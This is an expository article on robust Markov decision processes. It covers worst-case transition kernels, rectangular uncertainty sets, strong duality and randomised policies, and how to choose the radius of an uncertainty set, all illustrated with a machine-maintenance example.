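# Robust Markov Decision Processes: Planning and Learning Against Worst-Case Transition Models

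## What a robust Markov decision process is and when it is needed

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions when chance affects the results. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and the 1950s, often to decide how much stock a warehouse should hold. It now underlies most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An MDP assumes that the probability of each result is known, but in practice people estimate these probabilities from limited data, and the estimates are off by some unknown amount. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible ones and keeps the rest of the model. The goal is to find the way of acting whose worst result over that set is best.

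### The ordinary model

Suppose a factory has one machine, which on any day is either working or broken. These are the two *states*. When the machine is working, the owner chooses between two *actions*. Running it without servicing earns a *reward* of 10, and the machine is broken the next day with probability 0.1. If the owner also services it, the cost reduces the reward to 8, but the probability of a breakdown falls to 0.02. When the machine is broken, the owner has no decision to make. The breakdown costs 20 that day, and the machine works again the next.

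The probabilities in this description make up the *transition kernel*, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a table that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption about that table: the current state and action settle the probabilities, and the earlier past adds nothing. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always service". Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, measures a policy by its expected discounted *return*,

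$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward on day $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the machine, $\gamma = 0.9$. (One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the whole business closes for good on any given night, here one in ten.) The *value* of a state is the return that a policy earns when it starts from that state.

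Values satisfy a simple consistency condition: the value of today's state equals today's reward plus the discounted average of tomorrow's values. Suppose the owner always takes the same action in the working state, with reward $r$ and breakdown probability $p$. Then

$$v_W = r + 0.9\,\big[(1-p)\,v_W + p\,v_B\big], \qquad v_B = -20 + 0.9\,v_W .$$

Putting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in $v_W$ gives

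$$v_W = \frac{r - 18p}{0.1 + 0.09p}.$$

The 18 is the repair bill of 20, discounted by one day. Running the machine comes to 75.2 and servicing it to 75.0.

To find the best policy without trying them all, one uses the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

It has exactly one solution, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal, whatever the starting state. So the owner never needs to randomise or consult the machine's history. With $v_W = 75.23$ and $v_B = 47.71$, the bracket for the working state is 75.23 for running and 75.21 for servicing today and running from then on, so running is slightly better.

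### Why an estimated kernel misleads

If the machine's breakdown probability when run is 0.101 rather than 0.1, servicing is the better policy. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 90,000 days of records, so no owner will know it that precisely. Choosing the wrong policy does little harm when the two are almost equal in value. The harm comes from larger errors in the probability and from how they carry through the formula for the value.

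The breakdown probability $p$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction. Near $p = 0.1$, each increase of 0.01 lowers the value of running by about 2.3. The relation is also curved, so an estimate of $p$ that is right on average can still give a value that is too high on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.1, but the record is so short that the estimate is either 0 or 0.2, with equal chance. The resulting values are 100 and 54.2, which average 77.1, almost 2 above the true value.

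For a fixed policy in an MDP of any size, the values are $(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} r^{\pi}$, where $P^{\pi}$ and $r^{\pi}$ are the transition matrix and expected rewards under that policy. (For the machine, the determinant of $I-\gamma P^{\pi}$ is the denominator $0.1+0.09p$.) Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, note that the matrix inversion can turn any error in the kernel into a large error in the value, especially when the discount factor is close to 1.

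They checked how much this matters with six years of mailing records for 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing firm. They sorted the customers into 64 states according to how recently, how often and how expensively each had bought. They then split the customers into 250 groups of about 657,000 observations each, estimated a kernel and rewards from each group, and used each set of estimates to compute the value of the firm's existing mailing policy. The full data gave an average value of \$28.54. The 250 estimates averaged \$28.65, so there was hardly any bias, but 95% of them fell between \$26.59 and \$30.49, a range of roughly 14% of the full-data value despite the size of each group. This scatter reflects errors in the rewards as well as the kernel, so it can't all be attributed to the kernel. When they raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.996, the bias rose from 0.12% to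 2.38% of the value, and the standard deviation stayed larger than the bias throughout.

In an earlier analysis of the same firm, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) reports a relative error of 6.4% with 0.66 million transactions per segment and 2.9% with 16.26 million. If the error had shrunk with the square root of the sample size, as estimation errors usually do, it would have fallen to about 1.3%.

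All of this applies to a policy that the firm had already chosen. Choosing the policy with the same data adds a further error, which tends to make the chosen policy look better than it is, because optimisation favours actions whose estimated values are too high. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, whose random rewards both average zero. An analyst takes $n$ samples of each and picks the action with the higher sample mean. That sample mean is positive on average (about $0.56/\sqrt{n}$ if the samples are independent and each reward has standard deviation 1), although the action's true mean is zero.

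The same thing happens on a larger scale with the machine. The true probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.02. The owner knows the second exactly but estimates the first as either 0 or 0.2, as before. If the estimate is 0, the owner runs the machine and expects 100, and if it is 0.2, the owner services it and expects 75.0. On average, the owner expects 87.5 but gets 75.1.

A partial remedy is to choose the policy with one half of the data and estimate its value with the other half. This corrects the forecast if the errors in the two halves are independent, but it doesn't improve the choice of policy. Mannor and colleagues say they have no solution to that second problem and doubt that a general one exists, because the data don't contain the information needed to find the truly best policy.

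### The max-min problem

A robust MDP can't supply the missing information either. What it changes is the thing the owner asks for. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the *uncertainty set*, the set of kernels that the owner treats as possible, usually built around the estimated kernel, or *nominal model*. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The owner first commits to a policy. Then an imagined *adversary* (many papers say "nature"), knowing this policy, picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives it the lowest return. That kernel is the policy's *worst-case kernel*, and the return under it is the policy's *robust value*. The adversary is a device for obtaining a guarantee, and using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. As long as the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's return is at least its robust value. A set that contains the true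 kernel with probability 95% therefore gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 95%. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in a paper also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, start from a confidence region for this reason.

Suppose the owner's records only narrow the machine's breakdown probability to between 0 and 0.2 when it is run, and between 0 and 0.04 when it is serviced. As $p$ rises, the numerator shrinks and the denominator grows, so the adversary always chooses the highest value in the range.

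| Action when working | Reward | Nominal breakdown probability | Range | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 75.2 | 54.2 |
| Run with servicing | 8 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 | 75.0 | 70.3 |

Running is optimal in the ordinary MDP, and servicing is optimal in the robust one. By switching to servicing, the owner gives up 0.2 under the nominal model, which is the *price of robustness* here, and raises the worst case by 16.

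That trade-off is unusually favorable because of the numbers in this example. If the machine never broke down when run, running would be worth 100 and servicing at most 80, so the cautious owner would miss at least 20 without ever finding out. The robust choice also depends on the uncertainty set. If the owner could rule out breakdown probabilities above 0.12 for running, running would have the better worst case too (70.8 against 70.3). If both probabilities were known to within 0.001 from the records, running would be optimal in both the robust and the ordinary problem, and the extra work would be unnecessary. A robust model is worth using when errors in the kernel would hurt some of the available policies much more than others, and the data can't rule those errors out.

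Two other approaches to the same difficulty are milder than max-min. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the ordinary policy and bound how much it can lose when the true probabilities differ from the estimated ones by a given amount. Such a bound doesn't by itself produce a safer policy. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) replaces the worst case with percentile criteria, which judge a policy by the performance it reaches with a chosen probability.

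### Where the idea came from

Research on uncertain transition kernels is nearly as old as the Markov decision process itself. Silver (1963) studied the subject in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. The robust version is usually traced to Satia and Lave (1973), who treated the problem as a game in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They adapted policy iteration to it, a method that alternates between valuing a policy and improving it. They solved both the max-min case and the optimistic max-max case, which assumes the most favourable kernel in the set. An owner using max-max would run the machine, choosing 100 over 80. The paper also gives a Bayesian formulation, which replaces the set with a probability distribution over kernels.

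In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib gave faster algorithms for sets described by linear inequalities. They thought such sets were well suited to expressing statistical confidence limits and statements of likelihood in ordinary language.

The field in its current form dates from two papers written at about the same time in the early 2000s: *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), which circulated as a technical report before appearing in a journal in 2005, and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both address the problem that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. They showed that the Bellman equation still holds with a minimisation over transition kernels inside it, and that for well-chosen sets of kernels,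 solving it takes only slightly more computation than solving the ordinary one. According to Iyengar, earlier methods needed at least an order of magnitude more computation than an ordinary MDP, so this was a large practical improvement.

The two accounts differ slightly on who did what. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with getting the computational results first, but says they overlooked rectangularity, the assumption that the new equation depends on. Rectangularity roughly means that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choice elsewhere.

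The adversary in this game may have to choose one kernel and keep it, or it may be allowed to switch from day to day. The first version fits a real machine with a fixed but unknown breakdown rate, but the second is easier to solve. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the short conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, states that under its assumptions the two versions have the same optimal value when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted. In the machine example, the adversary's best choice is 0.2 every day, so it gains nothing from being able to switch.

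### Other kinds of not knowing

Iyengar follows decision theorists in reserving "uncertainty" for random quantities whose probabilities are known, and uses "ambiguity" when the probabilities themselves are unknown. Some papers therefore prefer the name "ambiguity set" to "uncertainty set", though usage never settled. Even an owner who knows for certain that $p = 0.1$ will have good months and bad months. Mannor and colleagues call the scatter of results under a known model *internal variance*, and the scatter due to errors in the estimated model *parametric variance*. A firm with a thousand machines that break down independently can nearly ignore internal variance, because good and bad luck average out across them. But if the true probability is 0.2 where the firm believed 0.1, each machine is worth 54.2 instead of 75.2, and averaging across machines does not reduce that error. A robust MDP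 deals with errors in the model. Its objective is still an expected return under each kernel, so an owner who dislikes swings in income for their own sake needs a different objective.

Errors in the rewards cause less trouble. In the machine's formula, $r$ appears only in the numerator, so the value of running changes linearly with $r$. At $p = 0.1$, overstating the daily reward by 1 overstates that value by 9.2, whatever the true reward, and reward errors that average to zero produce value errors that also average to zero. The same linearity holds for any fixed policy and kernel, which helps to explain why Grand-Clément describes uncertain rewards as the somewhat easier case.

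Observation errors are also a separate problem. If the owner has only an unreliable gauge to tell whether the machine is working, the state is uncertain even if the kernel is known exactly. Satia and Lave (1973) gave this problem its own model and algorithm in *Markovian Decision Processes with Probabilistic Observation of States*, published the same year as their paper on uncertain kernels.

The term "distributionally robust" MDP causes confusion because it refers to two different models. Papers on learning from samples often use it, and they nearly always mean the max-min problem that the factory owner faces. They call this problem distributionally robust because each row of the kernel is a probability distribution and the set contains the distributions near the estimated one. In operations research, the term usually refers to a related model in which the kernel is itself random and the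 decision maker doesn't know its distribution, so Grand-Clément lists distributionally robust MDPs among the models related to robust ones.

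## Choosing which transition errors can occur together

The owner in the machine example doubts two numbers, the breakdown probabilities with and without servicing, and the adversary may push both to the top of their ranges. Most real models contain hundreds of such numbers. Whoever builds the uncertainty set has to give each one a range and decide which combinations of errors are possible. The second decision affects how cautious the robust policy will be, and often whether a computer can find it.

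### What goes wrong with an arbitrary set

If any set of kernels is allowed, even the simplest task, valuing one fixed policy under its worst-case kernel, is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a proof adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether, given $n$ points and some one-way roads between them, there is a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

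The proof turns the road map into a robust MDP in which each point is a state with a single action. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the map's roads and in which, for each state, the probabilities of entering it from all states sum to 1. Each visit to the starting point gives a reward of 1 and the other points give none, so the adversary minimizes the return by keeping the process away from the start for as long as possible. The entry condition makes the process visit all the states it can reach equally often in the long run, so it returns to the start after at most $n$ steps on average. Because of discounting, irregular return times also give a higher expected return than regular ones with the same average. No kernel in the set can therefore bring the return below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is 2.44 for five points and $\gamma = 0.9$. The adversary reaches this bound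 only if the process comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a round trip through all the points. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether the map has such a round trip.

The difficulty comes from the entry condition, which ties the probabilities in each state to those in the others. The shape of the set in this proof doesn't cause the difficulty, since the set is convex and can be described by a few linear constraints.

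Linked errors cause a second problem, even in models small enough to solve by hand. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a robust MDP with a general uncertainty set may not. Suppose two states, A and B, both depend on the same unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first reward counts. In A, the sensible action earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, while the only other action always loses 1. In B, the safe action earns 0, while the risky one earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise.

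Someone who starts in B should play safe, because the adversary would answer the risky action with $p=0$. Now suppose that the process starts in A or B with equal chance. If the owner plays safe in B, the adversary sets $p=1$ and the worst-case return is 0. If the owner tosses a coin in B, the expected return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. The adversary would like $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B but has to settle on one value, and the coin toss exploits that conflict. So the right thing to do in B depends on whether the process might have started in A instead.

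### Rectangular sets

Both problems go away if the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. A set with this property is *s-rectangular*, and one can write it as a product over states,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_s ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ holds the permitted next-state distributions for all the actions in state $s$ together. An equivalent test is to take two kernels from the set, copy the entries for some states from one and the entries for the remaining states from the other, and see whether the result still belongs to the set. The set in the example with A and B fails this test, since the kernel with $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B isn't in it.

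An *sa-rectangular* set goes further and lets the adversary choose independently for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa} .$$

Usually $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains all distributions within some radius of the nominal one. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The term "rectangular" comes from plane geometry, where the two coordinates of a point in an upright rectangle can vary independently. Iyengar worked with sa-rectangular sets, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) trace the s-rectangular form to the economists Epstein and Schneider in 2003 and credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with studying it extensively.

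The machine's original set is sa-rectangular. To get one that is only s-rectangular, write the breakdown probability as $0.1+0.1u$ for running and $0.02+0.02w$ for servicing, where $u$ and $w$ are the errors as fractions of the largest error allowed for each action. In the original set, $u$ and $w$ can each take any value from $-1$ to $1$. Suppose the owner thinks it implausible that both estimates are badly wrong, and so requires $|u|+|w|\le 1$. The adversary must then divide a single error budget between the two actions.

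### The adversary's own decision process

If the owner follows a *stationary* policy (one that depends only on the current state), the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. In each state $s$, the adversary picks an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ and receives the negative of the owner's expected reward. The process then moves on according to the probabilities the adversary picked, averaged over the owner's actions. The adversary's actions are next-state distributions, and its policies are whole kernels. This works only because the set of allowed kernels is the product of the sets $\mathcal{P}_s$, since an ordinary MDP allows any action in one state to be combined with any action in another.

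The values of the policy under its worst-case kernel then solve a Bellman equation with a minimum in it,

$$v(s) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

and the solution is unique as long as the set is closed. As in any MDP, one choice is best from every starting state, so a single kernel is the worst from all of them at once. The set doesn't have to be convex for this.

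This also explains why finding the worst kernel for a given policy can be NP-hard, even though finding the best policy for a given kernel is easy. The return depends on the policy and the kernel in much the same way, through the products $\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$, but the set of policies is always a product over states, while the set of kernels is one only if the modeller defines it that way.

### Strong duality and randomised policies

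When the owner chooses the policy as well, one more condition matters. Suppose that the set is s-rectangular and closed, and that each $\mathcal{P}_s$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Then

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \max_\pi R(\pi,P),$$

and some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even in competition with policies that use the whole history. On the left the owner commits first, and on the right the adversary does. Moving second can never hurt, so the right side is always at least as large as the left. That the two are equal is the surprising part, and mathematicians call it *strong duality*. It implies that there is a pair of a policy and a kernel in which each is a best response to the other, as in a Nash equilibrium.

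The usual minimax theorems don't give this result directly, because they require a return that is concave in the policy and convex in the kernel (or something close to that), and in general it is neither. The proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* works one day at a time. If one holds tomorrow's values fixed, today's objective in each state is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities, so a minimax theorem applies there. Rectangularity then allows one to assemble the answers for the separate states into a single kernel. The one-step update in this argument is the *robust Bellman operator*,

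$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Applying the operator to any two sets of values multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma$. The operator therefore leaves exactly one set of values unchanged, the optimal robust values.

The outer maximum is over action probabilities, and the owner may need to randomize to reach it. Suppose that on each working day the owner services the machine with probability $1-x$ and runs it without servicing with probability $x$. The average breakdown probability rises by $0.1x$ if the adversary uses its whole budget on running, and by $0.02(1-x)$ if it uses the whole budget on servicing. The two increases are equal at $x = 1/6$. The average breakdown probability is then at most 0.05 and the average daily reward is 8.33, which gives a robust value of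 71.1 by the formula for $v_W$.

| Policy when working | Worst case, errors independent (sa-rectangular) | Worst case, errors share a budget (s-rectangular) |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Always service | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Run with probability 1/6, otherwise service | 67.3 | 71.1 |

A policy that always takes the same action gains nothing from the budget, because the adversary uses all of it on that action. Mixing actions forces the adversary to split the budget between them. If the adversary commits first and sets the breakdown probability at 0.118 for running and 0.036 for servicing, which uses the whole budget, both actions are worth 71.1 and no policy can do better. So the value is 71.1 whoever moves first.

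The best mixture of actions can require irrational probabilities even when all the data are rational, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. In an example from the same notes, the discount factor is 1/2 and there are two states, the second of which the process never leaves. Under the first action, the process leaves the first state with probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1 if it leaves. Under the second, it leaves with probability $1-p$ and earns 2 if it leaves. Staying earns nothing, and the adversary may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. Always taking the first action yields 0 because the adversary sets $p=0$, and always taking the second also yields 0 because the adversary sets $p=1$. If a policy takes the first action with probability $x$, its worst-case value is the smaller of $4(1-x)/(2-x)$, at $p=0$, and $2x/(1+x)$, at $p=1$. This value is highest when the two are equal, which requires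 $x^2+2x-2=0$. The solution is $x=\sqrt3-1\approx 0.73$, and the robust value is about 0.85.

Randomising can be awkward in practice. A doctor would find it hard to explain why a patient's treatment depended on a random number. With an sa-rectangular set the question doesn't arise, because a deterministic policy is always good enough. The minimum then splits up by action, and the robust Bellman operator becomes

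$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

For given values $v$, the worst distribution for servicing is the same whether or not the owner services the machine. The adversary can therefore choose a distribution for every action in advance and gains nothing from knowing the policy, so the order of the moves doesn't matter. This argument doesn't use convexity, so strong duality holds for closed sa-rectangular sets of any shape.

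Robust MDPs are nearly equivalent to stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two players with opposed interests jointly influence rewards and transitions. Satia and Lave already noted the connection in their paper on uncertain kernels. An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the players take turns: the owner picks an action, and the adversary sees it before picking the next-state distribution. An s-rectangular one corresponds to a game in which both move at the same time, so a predictable player can lose out, as in rock-paper-scissors. Players in a stochastic game can respond to each other's past moves, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP picks one kernel for good. This difference has no effect with discounted rewards and closed sets (convex ones in the s-rectangular case), because both sides then have optimal strategies that ignore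 the past. It does matter for some other objectives, such as long-run average reward.

### When it pays to learn the kernel

An s-rectangular problem can behave differently when its uncertainty set isn't convex. For example, suppose every move from a start state leads either to a good state, which pays 1, or to a bad state, which pays nothing, and both lead straight back to the start. There are two actions and two possible kernels. Under one kernel, the first action always reaches the good state and the second always reaches the bad one. Under the other kernel, it is the reverse. Only the transitions from the start state are uncertain, so the set of kernels is s-rectangular, but it isn't convex because it contains no mixtures of the two kernels.

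The best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit to the start and reaches the good state half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it earns

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 2.37 .$$

A policy with a memory can do much better. It tosses the coin once and looks at the result, which reveals the kernel, and from then on it always takes the action that leads to the good state. This earns

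$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx 4.29 .$$

An owner who knew the kernel from the beginning would earn 4.74, so the ignorance costs only half of the first reward.

Adding all mixtures of the two kernels makes the set convex. The adversary then picks the even mixture, under which both actions reach the good state half the time. Experience no longer helps the owner choose between the actions, so memory loses its value and the owner is back at 2.37. The added mixtures may describe real possibilities, or they may be a convenience that discards what the owner knows. For example, if a machine came from one of two factories with known failure rates, filling in the gap between the rates adds machines that don't exist.

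### An adversary that can switch

The analysis so far assumes that the adversary picks one kernel and keeps it. If it could choose again on every visit to the start, the owner could learn nothing about the next outcome from the first, and the coin toss would again be optimal at 2.37. For sa-rectangular sets and convex s-rectangular sets, letting the adversary switch does not change the optimal value. Against a stationary policy, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which it has a stationary best response, so it gains nothing by switching. This explains why Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the fixed and switching versions agree.

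For other sets, the worst case depends on what the adversary sees before it chooses. If it sees the current state first, it can play $p=1$ whenever the process is in A and $p=0$ whenever it is in B. The link between the two states then no longer protects the owner, whose guarantee falls from 1/4 to 0. In general, letting the adversary choose after seeing the state has the same effect as replacing the set with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it, or the smallest sa-rectangular set if the adversary also sees the action. This makes the problem more pessimistic but also easier to solve.

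An adversary that must choose a transition kernel before seeing the current state gains less, but it can still gain by switching kernels over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two states and one action, where staying in the same state earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. One kernel always sends the process to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and mixtures of the two are allowed. By alternating between the two kernels, the adversary keeps the process moving and holds the return at 0. With a single fixed kernel, the lowest return it can force at $\gamma=0.9$ is about 5. Against such an adversary, the agent may also need a policy that changes over time. In a four-state example with $\gamma = 1/2$, the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that uses different action probabilities at the first step guarantees 5/16.

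For a linked set, it therefore matters whether the real kernel can change over time. A machine's failure rate, for example, may change with the weather or the operator.

### The case against rectangularity

A rectangular adversary can make every error as bad as possible at the same time. Suppose that ten states each have one uncertain probability, and that a separate batch of data for each state gives an upper limit that the true probability has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. If the ten errors are independent, the chance that all ten probabilities exceed their limits is $0.025^{10}$, or about one in $10^{16}$. The rectangular set nevertheless contains the kernel with all ten at their limits, and that kernel may well determine the policy. Independent errors therefore don't justify a rectangular set, even though the adversary also chooses them independently, because statistical independence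 makes it very unlikely that all ten are bad at once.

In the machine example, suppose that repairs are also uncertain. The nominal model still has a broken machine working again the next day, but the chance that it stays broken, at a further cost of 20, could be as high as 0.5. If both states can depart from the nominal model together, the worst-case value is 62.8 for servicing and 26.0 for running. If only one of them can, the values are 70.3 and 54.2. The owner services the machine in both cases, but someone deciding whether to buy it for 65 would decline in the first case and buy in the second.

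Goyal and Grand-Clement are more concerned with errors that share a cause. When the same few underlying factors drive many transition probabilities, the errors in those probabilities move together, and a set that lets them vary separately contains kernels that could never occur. They propose *factor* sets, also called *r-rectangular* sets, in which every next-state distribution is a mixture of $r$ common ones:

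$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}^{i}\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}^i .$$

The weights $u_{sa}^i$ are known and fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ independently from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$. With a single factor, every state has the same next-state distribution, so the adversary can change it only for all states at once. Using a separate factor for every state-action pair recovers the sa-rectangular sets. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that strong duality holds and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal when the sets are convex and closed and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Joel Goh and coauthors had earlier used factor sets to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

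Other proposals limit how much can go wrong in total. The set in the repair example lets only one state deviate, which is a simple case of limiting the number of deviations. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* lists such a model, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". In 2016 Mannor and other coauthors proposed *k-rectangular* sets, an extension of s-rectangular sets that, according to Goyal and Grand-Clement, still allows an efficient solution.

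### Why rectangular sets persist

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) gives a negative result for these proposals. It shows that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming for all rewards, meaning that the robust values can be found as the fixed point of a Bellman-type operator. (Strictly, the condition applies to the set after all mixtures have been added.) The robust Bellman operator computes the worst distribution in one state at a time, so it gives the same values for a linked set as for the smallest rectangular set around it. Those values are right only if a single kernel in the original set is worst in every state at once, and this holds for all rewards only if the set is a product. A related theorem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* concerns the problem with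 A and B. Among closed convex sets, with at least two states and two actions, only s-rectangular sets guarantee a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

Factor sets avoid this by restricting the rewards, but they have a drawback that wasn't apparent when Goyal and Grand-Clement proposed them. Suppose the machine never breaks on a gentle day, and on a rough day it breaks with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.4, nominally 0.2. Half of all days are rough without servicing, and one in ten with it. The two breakdown probabilities and their ranges are the same as before, but the probabilities now rise and fall together. The adversary sets the unknown probability to 0.4, which puts both at the top of their ranges, so linking them doesn't change the worst case.

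Grand-Clément and colleagues show why this happens. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the adversary judges each next state only by its value, which is the same wherever the process comes from. The worst choice of a factor for one state-action pair is then the worst for all of them, so the adversary can do just as much harm when it has to choose the factor only once. Every stationary policy therefore has the same worst-case value under the factor set as under the smallest rectangular set that contains it. (In the example with A and B, the adversary faced a conflict because the rewards did depend on the next state.) More generally, any set for which dynamic programming works under this restriction on rewards has an equivalent rectangular set.

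This seems to contradict Goyal and Grand-Clement, who found in two numerical examples that their factor sets led to less cautious policies than an s-rectangular set. Both findings can be true if the s-rectangular set in that comparison was larger than the smallest one containing the factor set, in which case a tighter rectangular set would have produced the same improvement. Factor sets may still be a sensible way to turn knowledge about common causes into ranges, but they don't make the adversary any weaker than a well-chosen rectangular set does.

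The result doesn't cover k-rectangular sets in the same way, because work on those has so far dealt only with finite horizons. For other linked sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues point to approximation methods and to algorithms for sets with special structure, such as those based on norms. To keep the speed of dynamic programming with arbitrary rewards, the remaining ways to limit the adversary are to link the errors within each state, as the shared budget did for the machine, and to choose the size and shape of each state's set carefully.

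## Setting the size and shape of the uncertainty set

The usual construction first estimates a nominal model from recorded transitions. For each state-action pair, the modeller divides the number of times each next state followed by $n$, the number of records of that pair. The modeller then chooses a distance between probability distributions, which sets the shape of the uncertainty set, and a radius, which sets its size. Too small a radius may leave the true kernel outside the set, while too large a radius reduces performance because the policy must also protect against kernels that the records make implausible.

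### The percentile guarantee

One way to choose the radius is to decide how often the guarantee may fail. The robust value is a minimum over the set $\mathcal{P}$, so it can't exceed the return under the true kernel $P^*$ when $\mathcal{P}$ contains $P^*$. If $\mathcal{P}$ is built to contain $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust value of the robust policy $\hat\pi$ is a lower bound on its true return with at least that probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) states the result for sets of any shape, rectangular or not. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it doesn't matter that the owner chose $\hat\pi$ with the same data. An owner who relies on the robust value therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of a shortfall like that of the owner who expected 87.5 and got 75.1.

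"Probability" can have a frequentist or a Bayesian meaning here. A frequentist treats the kernel as fixed and the data as random, so a 95% set is one built by a method that would capture the kernel in 95% of repeated datasets. A Bayesian treats the kernel as random and, given the observed data, describes it with a *posterior* distribution that combines a prior belief with those data. The frequentist version needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues point out that it may need an excessive amount of data to give a useful bound.

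### A radius from counts

For the frequentist version, the most common distance is $L_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Let $p$ be the true next-state distribution for one pair and $\hat p$ the observed frequencies. Both sum to 1, so the next states that $\hat p$ overstates are out by the same total as those it understates, and

$$\lVert \hat p-p\rVert_1 = 2\max_{B}\,\big[\hat p(B)-p(B)\big],$$

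where $B$ runs over all sets of next states. For any one $B$, $\hat p(B)$ is the share of $n$ independent trials that ended in $B$. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share exceeds the true probability by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Now put $t=\varepsilon/2$ and add up these probabilities over all the sets $B$. With $S$ possible next states there are $2^S-2$ of them, leaving out the empty set and the full set, for which the difference is always zero. This gives Weissman's inequality, after the information theorist Tsachy Weissman:

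$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat p-p\rVert_1\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ (2^S-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius,

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}.$$

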